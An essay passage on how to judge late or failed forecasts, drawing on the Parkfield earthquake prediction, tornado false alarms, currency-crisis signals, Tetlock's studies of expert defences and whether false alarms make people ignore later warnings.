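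A random baseline can be too easy to beat. Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* discusses M8, a method that declares five-year periods of increased earthquake probability for particular regions. M8 apparently caught 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms that covered 20 percent of the available space and time, while alarms placed at random would have caught about nine. But most strong earthquakes happen in a small part of the map. If, say, three-quarters of them struck the busiest fifth of the area, a permanent alarm there would have caught 33 without any prediction method. A fair comparison would put the random alarms in the same places as the real ones. Similarly, a warning that AI will pass a certain test within three years deserves little credit if AI passes most such tests within three years.

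### Two minutes or two hours

Three-quarters of the tornado warnings that the US National Weather Service issued in 2008 were false alarms, a share that had hardly changed in twenty years, according to Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson in *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*. In 68 percent of the 13,593 false alarms they examined from 2000 to 2004, a tornado did touch down that day in the area covered by the same forecast office, so the forecasters had the right day and region but the wrong county or hour.

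The alarm table puts every false alarm in the same cell, whether or not the forecast office's area had tornadoes that day. On 15 September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached, the Tallahassee office issued 70 warnings that count as false alarms, on a day with 18 confirmed tornadoes in its area. On 18 February 2000, the Nashville office issued 40 false alarms, and the storm reports for central and eastern Tennessee listed no tornadoes, high winds or large hail.

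Lindsey Barnes and colleagues objected to this in 2007. As Hannah Barnes and her co-authors summarise the argument, a warning that misses by two minutes should get a different grade from one that misses by two hours. The 2007 proposal replaces hit and false alarm with five grades, which depend on how far the warning was off in intensity, place and time:

- *unwarned*, when an event comes with no warning;
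- *under-warned*, when the warning fell short of the event;
- *perfectly warned*;
- *over-warned*, when an event comes but falls short of the warning;
- *falsely warned*, when nothing comes.

Grades suit a warning that was right about direction and wrong about timing better than a yes/no verdict does. They are a coarser version of what the CRPS does for dates, but they don't need probabilities. However, somebody has to fix the boundaries between the grades before the event. The grades also don't correct for chance, so an office that warned every county every day would have many of its warnings upgraded from "false" to "over-warned".

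A sensible boundary would depend on how long people can keep up their response. A family that has gone down to the cellar will probably still be there two minutes after the warning ends, but not two hours later.

Some warnings recorded as false alarms were correct, but nobody saw the event. Weak or short-lived tornadoes in rural areas often go unconfirmed, so the official false alarm ratio is probably somewhat too high. Warnings about AI misuse have the same problem when the people responsible have reason to hide what they did.

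### Two years' notice of a currency crisis

Economists who try to predict currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value, want long notice. In the late 1990s Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart developed the signals approach, which followed monthly indicators such as exports, foreign reserves and the exchange rate. An indicator gives a signal in any month when it crosses a threshold, and the signal is good if a crisis begins within the next 24 months. A signal 23 months ahead counts as much as one from the month before, because the indicators are meant to detect a country's vulnerability, which may last a long time before something sets off a crisis.

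A window this long would make almost any forecaster look better than they are. Kaminsky and Reinhart dealt with this by using a *noise-to-signal ratio*, which divides the share of quiet months with a signal by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. An indicator that signals at random gets a ratio of about 1, and a lower ratio is better.

Suppose a country has two crises in twenty years. Of its 240 months, 48 fall within two years before a crisis and 192 don't. An indicator signals in 12 of the 48 pre-crisis months (25 percent) and 24 of the 192 others (12.5 percent), so the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.5. Two-thirds of its signals are false alarms, but it is still useful because a signal raises the chance of a crisis within two years from 20 to 33 percent.

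An economist who predicted a crisis every month would have a false-alarm ratio of 80 percent. With a five-year window, 120 months would count as pre-crisis, and the false-alarm ratio would drop to 50 percent. The longer window would not improve the economist's noise-to-signal ratio, which would be exactly 1 in both cases.

Kaminsky and Reinhart set each indicator's threshold where the ratio was lowest, which can favour indicators that rarely signal. If the indicator in the example had signalled only once in twenty years, and a crisis happened to follow, its ratio would be zero even though it missed the other crisis. A grader who cares about misses also has to check the hit rate.

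### The earthquake that was due by 1993

The best-documented alarm that came too early concerns Parkfield, a town on the San Andreas fault about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average one every 22 years. The last two were nearly identical, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) took the Parkfield earthquakes to be *characteristic earthquakes*, in which the same stretch of fault breaks repeatedly in the same way.

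In Bakun and Lindh's model, stress on the fault builds at a constant rate until the rock reaches its breaking point. Something may trigger an earthquake early, but none can come late, because the rock can't hold beyond that point. The 1934 earthquake came about a decade ahead of the pattern, so they treated it as early and left it out of the calculation. The other five lie close to a straight line with one earthquake every 21.7 years, which put the next one in January 1988, give or take 5.2 years.

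The US Geological Survey (USGS), where both of them worked, announced the forecast in April 1985 after a federal and a state panel had endorsed it. USGS's *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985) gave a chance of "over 90 percent" for an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 between 1985 and 1993. People usually quote 95 percent, which comes from the confidence interval in the paper.

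Bakun and Lindh were much more cautious in a note at the end of that paper, where they wrote that the significance of the interval was "extremely limited" because it rested on so few earthquakes. Another method gave them a 67 percent chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, compared with 31 percent if earthquakes struck Parkfield at random at their usual rate. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, thought a less contrived forecast would have given a chance of about 60 percent, give or take 20 points.

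The earthquake didn't come, and how much this counted against the model depends on which version of the forecast is used. The window had a 69 percent chance of staying quiet if earthquakes were random, 33 percent under the cautious version and 5 percent under the famous one. By Bayes' rule, the lack of an earthquake cut the odds of the cautious version, relative to random earthquakes, by a factor of two, and those of the famous version by a factor of 14. Jackson writes that only weak conclusions can be drawn from the failure of a single prediction such as this one. That seems right for the cautious version but too lenient for the famous one.

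### After the window closed

Because of the forecast, USGS and the state of California each put $1 million into the Parkfield experiment, and scientists installed more than 20 networks of instruments there. They hoped to record the earthquake from close by and, more ambitiously, to give up to three days' notice of it. In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake set off the highest level of alert, as Roeloffs and Langbein describe in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*. Officials told the public that there was a 37 percent chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. None came, either then or after another alert of the same level in November 1993. If the 37 percent figure was right, there was about a 40 percent chance that neither alert would be followed by such an earthquake, so the two false alarms are no reason to doubt the figure.

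The official window closed on 31 December 1992. A working group that included outside scientists and emergency officials then reviewed the experiment and published its conclusions in USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*. The group found the model too simple for Parkfield. It wrote that the forecast should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong, which would have widened the window. But it rejected the idea that the experiment had "failed", and it still considered Parkfield the most likely place in the country to record a moderate earthquake.

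This defence is that the forecast was wrong only about timing, but it is a good one because the group gave a new probability that others could grade. The group put the chance of an earthquake at about 10 percent a year. Individual estimates varied widely. For October 1993 to the end of 1994, Roeloffs and Langbein list 30, 15 and 9 percent, depending on how regular one thinks the earthquakes are and which ones one counts.

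The earthquake finally came on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. Nobody was hurt. It was 11 years and 9 months after the window had closed. At 10 percent a year, there was a 29 percent chance of waiting that long or longer, so the working group's estimate holds up well. The original forecast had a mixed result:

| Part of the forecast | Expected | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Parkfield section of the fault | As expected |
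| Size | About magnitude 6 | 6.0 |
| Date | January 1988, give or take 5.2 years | September 2004 |
| Course | Starts in the northwest, runs southeast | Started in the southeast, ran northwest |
| Foreshock | Likely | None of magnitude 5 |

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) calls the Parkfield earthquake the world's best recorded up to that time, thanks to the instruments that the forecast had brought there. Those instruments registered nothing unusual before the earthquake. In its three-day warnings, the Parkfield experiment had at least two false alarms, one miss and no hits.

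### One earthquake, two grades

In 1988 another official group gave Parkfield a more than 90 percent chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake by 2018. The 2004 earthquake was a hit for that forecast, with 13 years to spare, but it was late for the 1985 forecast by more than the length of that forecast's window.

The successful Parkfield forecast added little to what the usual earthquake rate there already implied. According to *Forecasting ability of a multi-renewal seismicity model for Italy* (2013), that rate would produce about 1.5 such earthquakes in thirty years. If they came at random, the chance of at least one would be 78 percent, compared with the forecast of 90 percent. The other seven segments of the fault got less than 40 percent each, but their usual rates imply only 10 to 18 percent, so a forecast of 30 percent for one of them would have been much more informative. Under a rule that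 weighs time spent on alarm against events caught, as a Molchan diagram does, five of the eight segments should have been on permanent alert after 1988. Using the same thirty-year horizon for every segment made Parkfield look the most dangerous.

Counting the 2004 earthquake as a late success for the 1985 forecast also means judging the forecast against a higher chance of a random hit. Moving the end of the window from the spring of 1993 to September 2004 raises that chance from 31 to about 59 percent.

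### Did the model survive?

Seismologists agree that the 1985 Parkfield prediction got the date wrong. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, go further and argue that the 2004 earthquake was a different one, rather than the predicted one arriving late. They say it differed in character from the forecast, and that a simple model of random earthquakes would have led people to expect something like it anyway. They also found the forecast too vague in several respects to count as a prediction.

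William Bakun, who had made the forecast with Lindh, studied the 2004 earthquake with a larger group. They conceded that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible. But Harris and Arrowsmith cite their work for the view that the timing of Parkfield earthquakes may not be random. The earthquake's location and size also fit the idea that this stretch of fault tends to break as a unit.

A large earthquake at nearby Coalinga in May 1983 may have contributed to the delay by changing the stress on the fault, but researchers have calculated that it could have added at most a few years. Bakun and Lindh had already mentioned Coalinga in 1985 and said that its effect on the timing was unknown. Ground measurements also counted strongly against the idea that the fault breaks at a fixed level of strain. Long before 2004, the fault had built up as much strain as it released in 1966, but it had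 not broken.

More fundamentally, seismologists disagree about whether Parkfield's earthquakes were ever regular. The pattern rests on only five intervals between six earthquakes, and Parkfield drew attention because those intervals looked even. Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, asked whether random events could produce such a pattern if the most striking sequence were picked from many earthquake catalogues. Historical records also suggest two smaller earthquakes on the fault in 1877 and 1908, and including them shortens the average interval from 22 years to about 13. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) adds that the sizes of Parkfield's earthquakes follow the same distribution as elsewhere, without the surplus at magnitude 6 that the characteristic model implies.

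Defenders of the model can make it less precise. The 38-year wait was the longest in the record, and Gonzalez, Gomez and Pacheco (2004), in *Updating seismic hazard at Parkfield*, note that it significantly changed both the average interval and the estimated regularity. The average is now nearly 25 years and the standard deviation about 9, up from 7. A model with these numbers is consistent with the 2004 earthquake but gives much less guidance about when the next one will come. Jackson and Kagan similarly complain that the versions in official hazard calculations have more adjustable parts and are therefore harder to refute.

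Savage (1993) explained how to judge a late earthquake in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, eleven years before the earthquake came. He wrote that even if it came soon, less contrived hypotheses would explain it better. An event supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than rival theories did. The 1985 forecast differed from its rivals only in the date it gave, since they all implied that another magnitude 6 earthquake would eventually strike Parkfield.

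## When experts say they were only off on timing, should they be believed?

Seismologists could use ground measurements to argue about Parkfield. Specialists in politics rarely have evidence that good, so they can more easily explain away a failed prediction. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how they do this. He had specialists make five-year predictions about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. Afterwards they rated, on nine-point scales, how far they agreed with various explanations of the outcome. Tetlock calls these explanations *belief-system defences* because they protect the theory behind a forecast when the forecast fails.

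One explanation the specialists rated was bad luck on timing. Those whose predictions had failed gave it 6.1 on average, and those whose predictions had come true gave it 4.5. The gap was much wider for Canada, at 8.0 against 4.4, but there was no such gap for South Africa. The specialists who had been wrong were also almost as confident in their reading of events as before.

The ratings alone don't prove that the specialists were making excuses. Someone who predicts that Canada will break up presumably sees strong pressures pushing it apart, and would expect it to break up later if it hasn't yet. The specialists' lasting confidence in their theories is better evidence of bias, because a failed prediction should have made them less confident, whatever they thought about timing.

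Tetlock linked the defences to *need for closure*, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Specialists who scored high on it and liked simple explanations were especially ready to say that a predicted event had nearly happened, and especially reluctant to admit that history had nearly gone another way when this would have counted against their theory. Tetlock's subtitle, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", describes both habits.

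He also cautioned that a defence may be correct even if the person using it has a motive. In October 1995, for example, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6 to 49.4 percent, so anyone who said afterwards that Canada had come close to breaking up had a point.

### What became of the late predictions

The five-year periods had all ended by 1998, so any predicted event that was merely late has had at least 28 more years to happen. Quebec is still part of Canada. The Communist Party has not returned to power in Moscow, and white-minority rule has not returned to South Africa.

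Suppose a specialist had given Quebec a 50 percent chance of leaving Canada within five years. If the pressure to leave had stayed the same, the chance of Quebec remaining for 28 years would have been about 2 percent. The specialist could reply that the pressure was always weaker, with perhaps a 2 percent chance of a break-up each year, which gives a 57 percent chance of 28 years without one. But then the chance of a break-up within the original five years was less than 10 percent, and the specialist had no good reason to predict one.

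Some late predictions do come true. In the interview *How to Win at Forecasting* (Tetlock, 2012), Tetlock gave examples of what people say after such failures, such as that Nigeria's disintegration is just a matter of time, or that the Dow Jones share index, which was supposed to hit 36,000 by 2000, will get there eventually. Nigeria is still one country, but the Dow passed 36,000 in November 2021, about two decades late.

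The forecaster deserves very little credit for the Dow eventually reaching 36,000. The index ended 1999 at about 11,500 and needed to grow by only about 5 percent a year to get there when it did, which is roughly its average growth over the twentieth century. Anyone who had extended the past trend would have expected the same thing, much as anyone who knew Parkfield's history expected another earthquake there.

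### How far experts changed their minds

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a much larger project, which ran for almost twenty years. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that experts rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or strengthening it. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance.

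The way experts thought separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything *hedgehogs*, and those who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas *foxes*. Foxes forecast better, and they changed their minds more when they lost a *reputational bet*, a prediction on which their own view of the world and a rival view disagreed.

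Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much people should change their beliefs after a prediction turns out right or wrong. According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes made 59 percent of that change when they were wrong, and hedgehogs made only 19 percent. When they were right, foxes made 60 percent of it and hedgehogs 80 percent. Both groups changed their beliefs too little, but hedgehogs did so mainly when they were wrong.

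Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory under which an event has a 90 percent chance of happening. Under the rival theory, the chance is 30 percent. The event doesn't happen. Later the expert predicts another event, with the same chances under each theory, and it happens.

| Confidence in the theory | At the start | After losing the first bet | After winning the second |
|---|---|---|---|
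| Following Bayes' rule | 80% | 36% | 63% |
| Typical fox | 80% | 54% | 69% |
| Typical hedgehog | 80% | 72% | 85% |

After one wrong prediction and one right one, the hedgehog is more confident than at the start. A person with habits like these can make failed predictions for years and sincerely feel that events are proving them right. The percentages are averages for two groups, though, and individuals differed, with some hedgehogs becoming more confident after losing a bet.

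Memory makes this worse, because both kinds of expert tended to recall giving what happened a higher probability than they had, and hedgehogs did so more. Someone who said "within five years" but remembers saying "perhaps within ten" won't think they were wrong.

### Seven defences and one special case

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts in the book used after their forecasts failed. The examples here show how someone who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada by 1997 might use each one.

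| Defence | What the forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "I assumed the government would offer Quebec nothing, and it offered something." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen what changed voters' minds." |
| A close call | "The referendum failed by about one percentage point." |
| Right forecast, wrong time | "Quebec will leave. It is only a matter of time." |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast politics five years ahead." |
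| The right mistake | "It was safer to prepare for a break-up than to be surprised by one." |
| Bad luck | "I said it was likely, not certain." |

Historians can at least study whether a close call was really close. A timing defence is about the future, so no evidence about the past can settle it, and the person who makes it can wait indefinitely. "The right mistake" is a claim about which error would do more harm. It can be a good reason for having given a warning, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

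Some failed forecasts are bad luck, since someone who gives many events a 90 percent chance should be wrong about a tenth of them. But Tetlock found that political analysts who said they were 80 or 90 percent confident were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. Chance accounts for 10 to 20 of the 30 to 40 misses in every hundred such forecasts, so about half of the misses need another explanation.

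Experts who claim a condition wasn't met can be especially hard to prove wrong. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock respond to the economist John Cochrane, who had suggested that hedgehogs might be good at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. They reply that governments rarely adopt exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can easily say that the test didn't count. They also knew of virtually no evidence that experts predict policy changes better than they predict anything else.

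### Credit for being almost right

Tetlock took the defences seriously enough to build them into his scoring. Using what he called *fuzzy-set adjustments*, he could count a forecast as partly true if the event nearly happened or the forecaster said it was still coming.

Suppose one hypothetical forecaster gave Quebec a 90 percent chance of leaving Canada and another gave it 10 percent. Quebec stayed, so their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01. If a grader treats the departure as 30 percent true, the outcome counts as 0.3 instead of 0, and the scores become 0.36 and 0.04. The first forecaster's score improves a lot but is still much worse than the second's. The two tie only if the grader counts the departure as half true, which is very generous for an event that didn't happen.

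The real results were similar. Partial credit helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more failures to excuse, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between them. So even a reader who accepts many of the timing defences has no reason to stop ranking foxes above hedgehogs.

Experts also applied the defences unevenly. Many said that a near miss shouldn't count against them, but Collins writes that almost none said the same for rivals who had predicted other events that didn't happen. If near misses were evidence about how the world works, they would help whoever had made the prediction.

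Some hedgehogs argued that the test was too short. They said irreversible trends made the long-run shape of the world clear, even if particular events were not. This is very close to saying they were right about direction and wrong about timing. Collins replies that hedgehogs held very different ideologies and expected history to go in different directions. At most a few of them could be right about the long run, but all of them could use this defence.

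A fairer defence of hedgehogs is that when something really surprising happens, one of them has usually predicted it. Gardner and Tetlock accept this, but hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms. Gardner and Tetlock write that it is a value judgement whether the occasional spectacular success justifies those false alarms. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold successes, but no reasonable amount made up for the failures.

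The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. The hedgehogs' errors went in different directions and partly cancelled out. Someone who listens to several bold forecasters with opposing views may therefore be well informed, but listening to only one probably isn't enough.

### Forecasts over 25 years

If short tests are unfair to people who understand slow trends, one answer is to wait longer. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited forecasts Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Each person had estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, all of these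 forecast periods had ended.

Asking forecasters about three periods at once deals with timing well, because they have to say beforehand how late an event might be, and no grader has to decide afterwards whether a late event came close enough. North Korea, for example, first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Someone who in 1988 gave that more than a 50 percent chance for all three periods would have had false alarms at 5 and 10 years and a hit at 25.

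Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons did well. These are the average probabilities that they and the non-specialists gave:

| Horizon | Specialists, when it happened | Specialists, when it didn't | Non-specialists, when it happened | Non-specialists, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 58% | 3% | 38% | 5% |
| 10 years | 62% | 4% | 44% | 6% |
| 25 years | 72% | 9% | 52% | 13% |

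Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, since it makes their own field look important. They looked at all the forecasts above 50 percent and counted how many were wrong. For specialists it was 15 out of 66, or 23 percent, and for the others 37 out of 83, or 45 percent. (They call this a false-positive rate, but since they divide by the number of alarms, it is a false-alarm ratio.)

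The specialists had fewer misses as well as fewer false alarms. In cases where a country did become a declared nuclear power, they had put the probability above 50 percent in 51 of 69 (74 percent), compared with 46 of 111 (41 percent) for the non-specialists. These counts leave out forecasts of exactly 50 percent.

Expertise made little difference in forecasting border changes. The false-alarm ratio was 24 percent for specialists and 27 percent for the others, and both groups missed most of the changes. Expertise may have helped more with forecasts about nuclear weapons because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while borders depend on politics. The record of AI warnings shows a similar split between forecasts about capabilities and forecasts about jobs.

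These results suggest giving more weight to "it is coming, but later" from specialists in some fields than in others. But the evidence is thin. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers during the period, so the hundreds of forecasts are far from independent. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of succeeding, and they present the results as a reason for better studies.

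### What if Iran had built the bomb?

With so few events, one close call could have changed the ranking, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. They measured the specialists' lead over the others in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores vary. Under the actual history, the lead was 0.40.

If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the lead would have grown slightly, to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, it would have shrunk to 0.36. For borders, imagining that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had each broken away made everyone's scores slightly worse, but specialists still did no better than the others.

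This is a much better use of close calls than the one Tetlock found in 1998, because the adjustment applies to every forecaster at once and the grader can see whether it changes the conclusion, which it hardly did here.

Nuclear war was an exception. In 1997 specialists had put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5 percent within ten years, and non-specialists at 13 percent. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse:

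| | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no war (as happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Brier score, war by 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Logarithmic score, no war (as happened) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic score, war by 2007 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that forecasts of catastrophes should be scored logarithmically. They think its harsher penalties would bring forecasters' interests closer to those of society, which has much more to lose from an underestimated catastrophe than from an overestimated one.

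The argument is sound, but its implications are more limited than they may seem. Both rules are proper, so a forecaster should report the same belief under either. The logarithmic rule's advantage is that it better distinguishes very small risks, but this study couldn't show it because participants answered in steps of 10 percentage points and the researchers counted every zero as 1 percent. With averages like those in the table, changing the rule makes little difference. If there had been a war by 2007, the specialists' penalty would have been 16 percent larger than the non-specialists' under the Brier score and 22 percent larger under the logarithmic one.

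We can't use either rule to tell whether 25 years without nuclear war were safe or lucky. If the true risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through them without a war would still have been 28 percent. Those years therefore neither refute nor support a 1997 prediction that nuclear war was likely to come eventually.

### Saying beforehand what would change your mind

Tetlock and colleagues also noticed that their own data would probably not settle the debate over long-range forecasting, because each side could explain away almost any result. People who think such forecasting is hopeless could say that the nuclear questions were easy, and people who think it is possible could say that the border specialists had been rushed.

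Their remedy borrows from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described a scientific research programme as a hard core of basic assumptions surrounded by a protective belt of additional ones. When a prediction fails, supporters adjust the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos considered an adjustment progress if it led to new discoveries, but not if it only explained away the failure.

The proposal starts with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which rivals design a study together. Each side must first describe the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. They then agree to limit the excuses either may use later, and state in numbers what they expect and how much each possible result would change their minds.

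In one of their examples, sceptics see a 10 percent chance that a study will find specialists more than 0.3 standard deviations ahead on forecasts beyond 25 years, and their opponents see a 50 percent chance. An observer who starts out finding both sides equally credible should put the chance that the opponents are right at 83 percent if the study finds such a lead. If it doesn't, the observer should put the chance that the sceptics are right at 64 percent. Both sides know this before the study begins, so neither can say afterwards that the result was unimportant.

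Reviewers then fill in a *Lakatosian scorecard*, which grades each side on *threat deflection* (how forcefully it dismisses awkward findings) and *generativity* (how far its explanations lead to new, testable predictions). A side can deflect a great deal and still do well if it also produces good predictions. It fails if it goes back on its bets without offering a testable reason.

For example, rushed conditions are a weak explanation for the border specialists' poor results, because the nuclear specialists were equally rushed and did well. Those who believe in long-range forecasting might instead say that the science of borders is less developed. This explanation is more promising if they also predict how much accuracy will improve as a science matures, since others can check the prediction.

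Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grades would be subjective, and that one reviewer's dogmatism may be another's reasonable defence. Getting well-known forecasters to take part is a more practical problem. Gardner and Tetlock explained in 2011 that a famous pundit would refuse because a bad result would damage the pundit's reputation, and even a fairly good one would probably fall short of what admirers expect. Some researchers have been willing, and Tetlock's October 2025 CV lists a paper by Rosenberg and colleagues on an adversarial collaboration about AI risk.

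### Telling a sound defence from an excuse

Most warnings come without a scorecard, but a reader can apply much of the same thinking to a single timing defence.

The first thing to check is whether the original forecast left room for a late event. Suppose someone gave an event a 50 percent chance within five years and 60 percent within 25. If five years pass without it, their forecast implies only a 20 percent chance that it will happen in the next 20. They contradict that forecast if they now say the event is only a matter of time. Someone who said 20 percent within five years and 60 percent within 25 can still claim a 50 percent chance. A forecast with only one date can't be checked this way, so it is worth asking forecasters for a second, later date at the outset.

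An expert's explanation for a delay should also predict something besides the delay. Hinton said that he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. If that conservatism held AI back, AI should spread faster where regulators and insurers are more permissive. Europe has certified software that reports some normal scans without a radiologist's direct review, ahead of American regulators, which fits his explanation but is only weak evidence for it. If hospitals turned out to be equally slow everywhere, Hinton would need another explanation, and readers should be less willing to accept the new one.

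People who say they were only wrong about timing should accept the same defence from their opponents. Anyone who says that a predicted AI disaster is merely late has to allow that a predicted collapse in AI investment may be merely late too. If they accept only the first, their argument depends on which prediction they like.

A sound defence also requires the forecaster to be less confident than before the date passed and to give a new forecast that could be proved wrong. The Parkfield working group did this when it replaced an expired forecast window with a chance of about 10 percent a year. Hinton only partly did so, because he declined to be held to his revised estimate.

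People can be too suspicious of experts whose forecasts fail. Tetlock imagines that the election forecaster Nate Silver had given Barack Obama an 80 percent chance in 2012 and Obama had lost. Many people would have dismissed Silver as a hack, although an 80 percent forecast should fail one time in five. One failure should lower trust only somewhat.

An event may still happen even if a forecaster defends the missed date badly. People who expected the Dow to reach 36,000 "eventually" were right, but they could have said the same in any year and at any level of the index. Even an investor in 2000 who believed them about the direction had no reason to buy shares because of their forecast.

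## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A careful reader can work out how much a missed date should lower trust in the person who gave it, but most people never do. Those who issue warnings have long worried that the public will stop listening after false alarms. If they are right, a false alarm does harm even when the warning was reasonable, because people will be slower to act when the danger is real.

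People might stop responding to warnings for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In the *false-alarm effect*, people respond less because earlier warnings proved false. In *warning fatigue*, they respond less because they have received so many warnings, correct or not. A town that gets two flood alerts in ten years, both wrong, might show a false-alarm effect, but two alerts are too few to cause warning fatigue. A woman whose phone sounds an alarm for every missing child in a large state might tire of the alerts even though each child really was missing. More accurate forecasts would help the town but not the woman, who needs fewer alerts.

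Most of the evidence comes from natural hazards, and it is surprisingly mixed.

### Two hurricanes that missed

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter used these orders to look for a false-alarm effect. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team began interviewing residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops. Of the 271 people interviewed, 42 percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran.

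Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't show that the first false alarm did no harm. Without Bertha, perhaps 70 percent would have left. The share of people who did the same thing both times, 76 percent, is more informative. If these percentages all refer to the same people, about 21 percent stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only about 3 percent, or one in fourteen of those who had left for Bertha, did the reverse. The false alarm may also have encouraged some of the people who stayed for Bertha to stay again, since staying had turned out well.

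About a third of respondents said they would leave for the next hurricane, 48 percent said it depended, and 21 percent said they would stay. The most common reason for staying was that they thought their homes were safe. Only a few blamed false alarms, including one who complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Of those who said they would stay, 81 percent had stayed for both storms in 1996.

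Dow concluded that false alarms played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave, but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Between 15 and 18 percent of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6 to 8 percent who named the governor's office. These findings are compatible because someone who distrusted the governor could still watch the storm's track on television and decide to leave.

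People can also draw opposite lessons from the same escape. Dillon's *Close encounters* studies near misses, in which someone has good reason to expect a disaster and avoids it by chance, as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. People who take the escape as a sign that they are safe prepare less for the next storm, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened prepare more. Dillon thinks a near miss changes how bad people expect a disaster to be, not how likely they think it is. If so, describing the damage that nearly occurred may work better than repeating the odds to someone who has been lucky.

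### Do more false alarms mean more deaths?

Hurricane evacuations are rare, so few people experience many false ones. Tornado warnings are much more common, and most in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared otherwise similar US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 that struck areas with different false-alarm ratios. They estimated that when the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes caused 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

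If false alarms caused the entire rise in deaths, they must have changed people's behaviour a lot. Suppose that taking shelter cuts a person's risk of death by 80 percent, and that half the people in a tornado's path normally take shelter. The share who shelter would have to fall from 50 to 41 percent for deaths to rise by 12 percent, and to 28 percent for deaths to rise by 29 percent.

The data record who died, not who sheltered, so they don't show directly whether people responded less to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect casualties. The Southeast, for example, has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to warn about accurately, and many mobile homes, which make tornadoes deadlier. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other influences on casualties and still found the link between false alarms and casualties when they measured the false-alarm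 ratio over different areas and periods. But they could adjust only for the differences they included in their model.

People who lack shelter can easily seem to have ignored a warning, as two tornadoes in Georgia show. On 22 January 2017, one killed 11 people in and around Adel, 19 minutes after a warning was issued. The other killed five in Albany about twelve hours later. Eleven of the 16 dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for southern Georgia that day, so someone reading the casualty figures might well suspect that people had stopped listening.

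Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors and found that they had followed the threat and tried to respond as it developed, but many had nowhere safe to go. The interviews can't show what the people who died were thinking, and survivors may remember themselves as more attentive than they were. Still, the two parks had no shelter, and more accurate warnings would not have fixed that problem.

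Even if the false-alarm effect is as large as Simmons and Sutter estimate, that doesn't mean forecasters should warn less often. They estimate that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

### What people did after the warning

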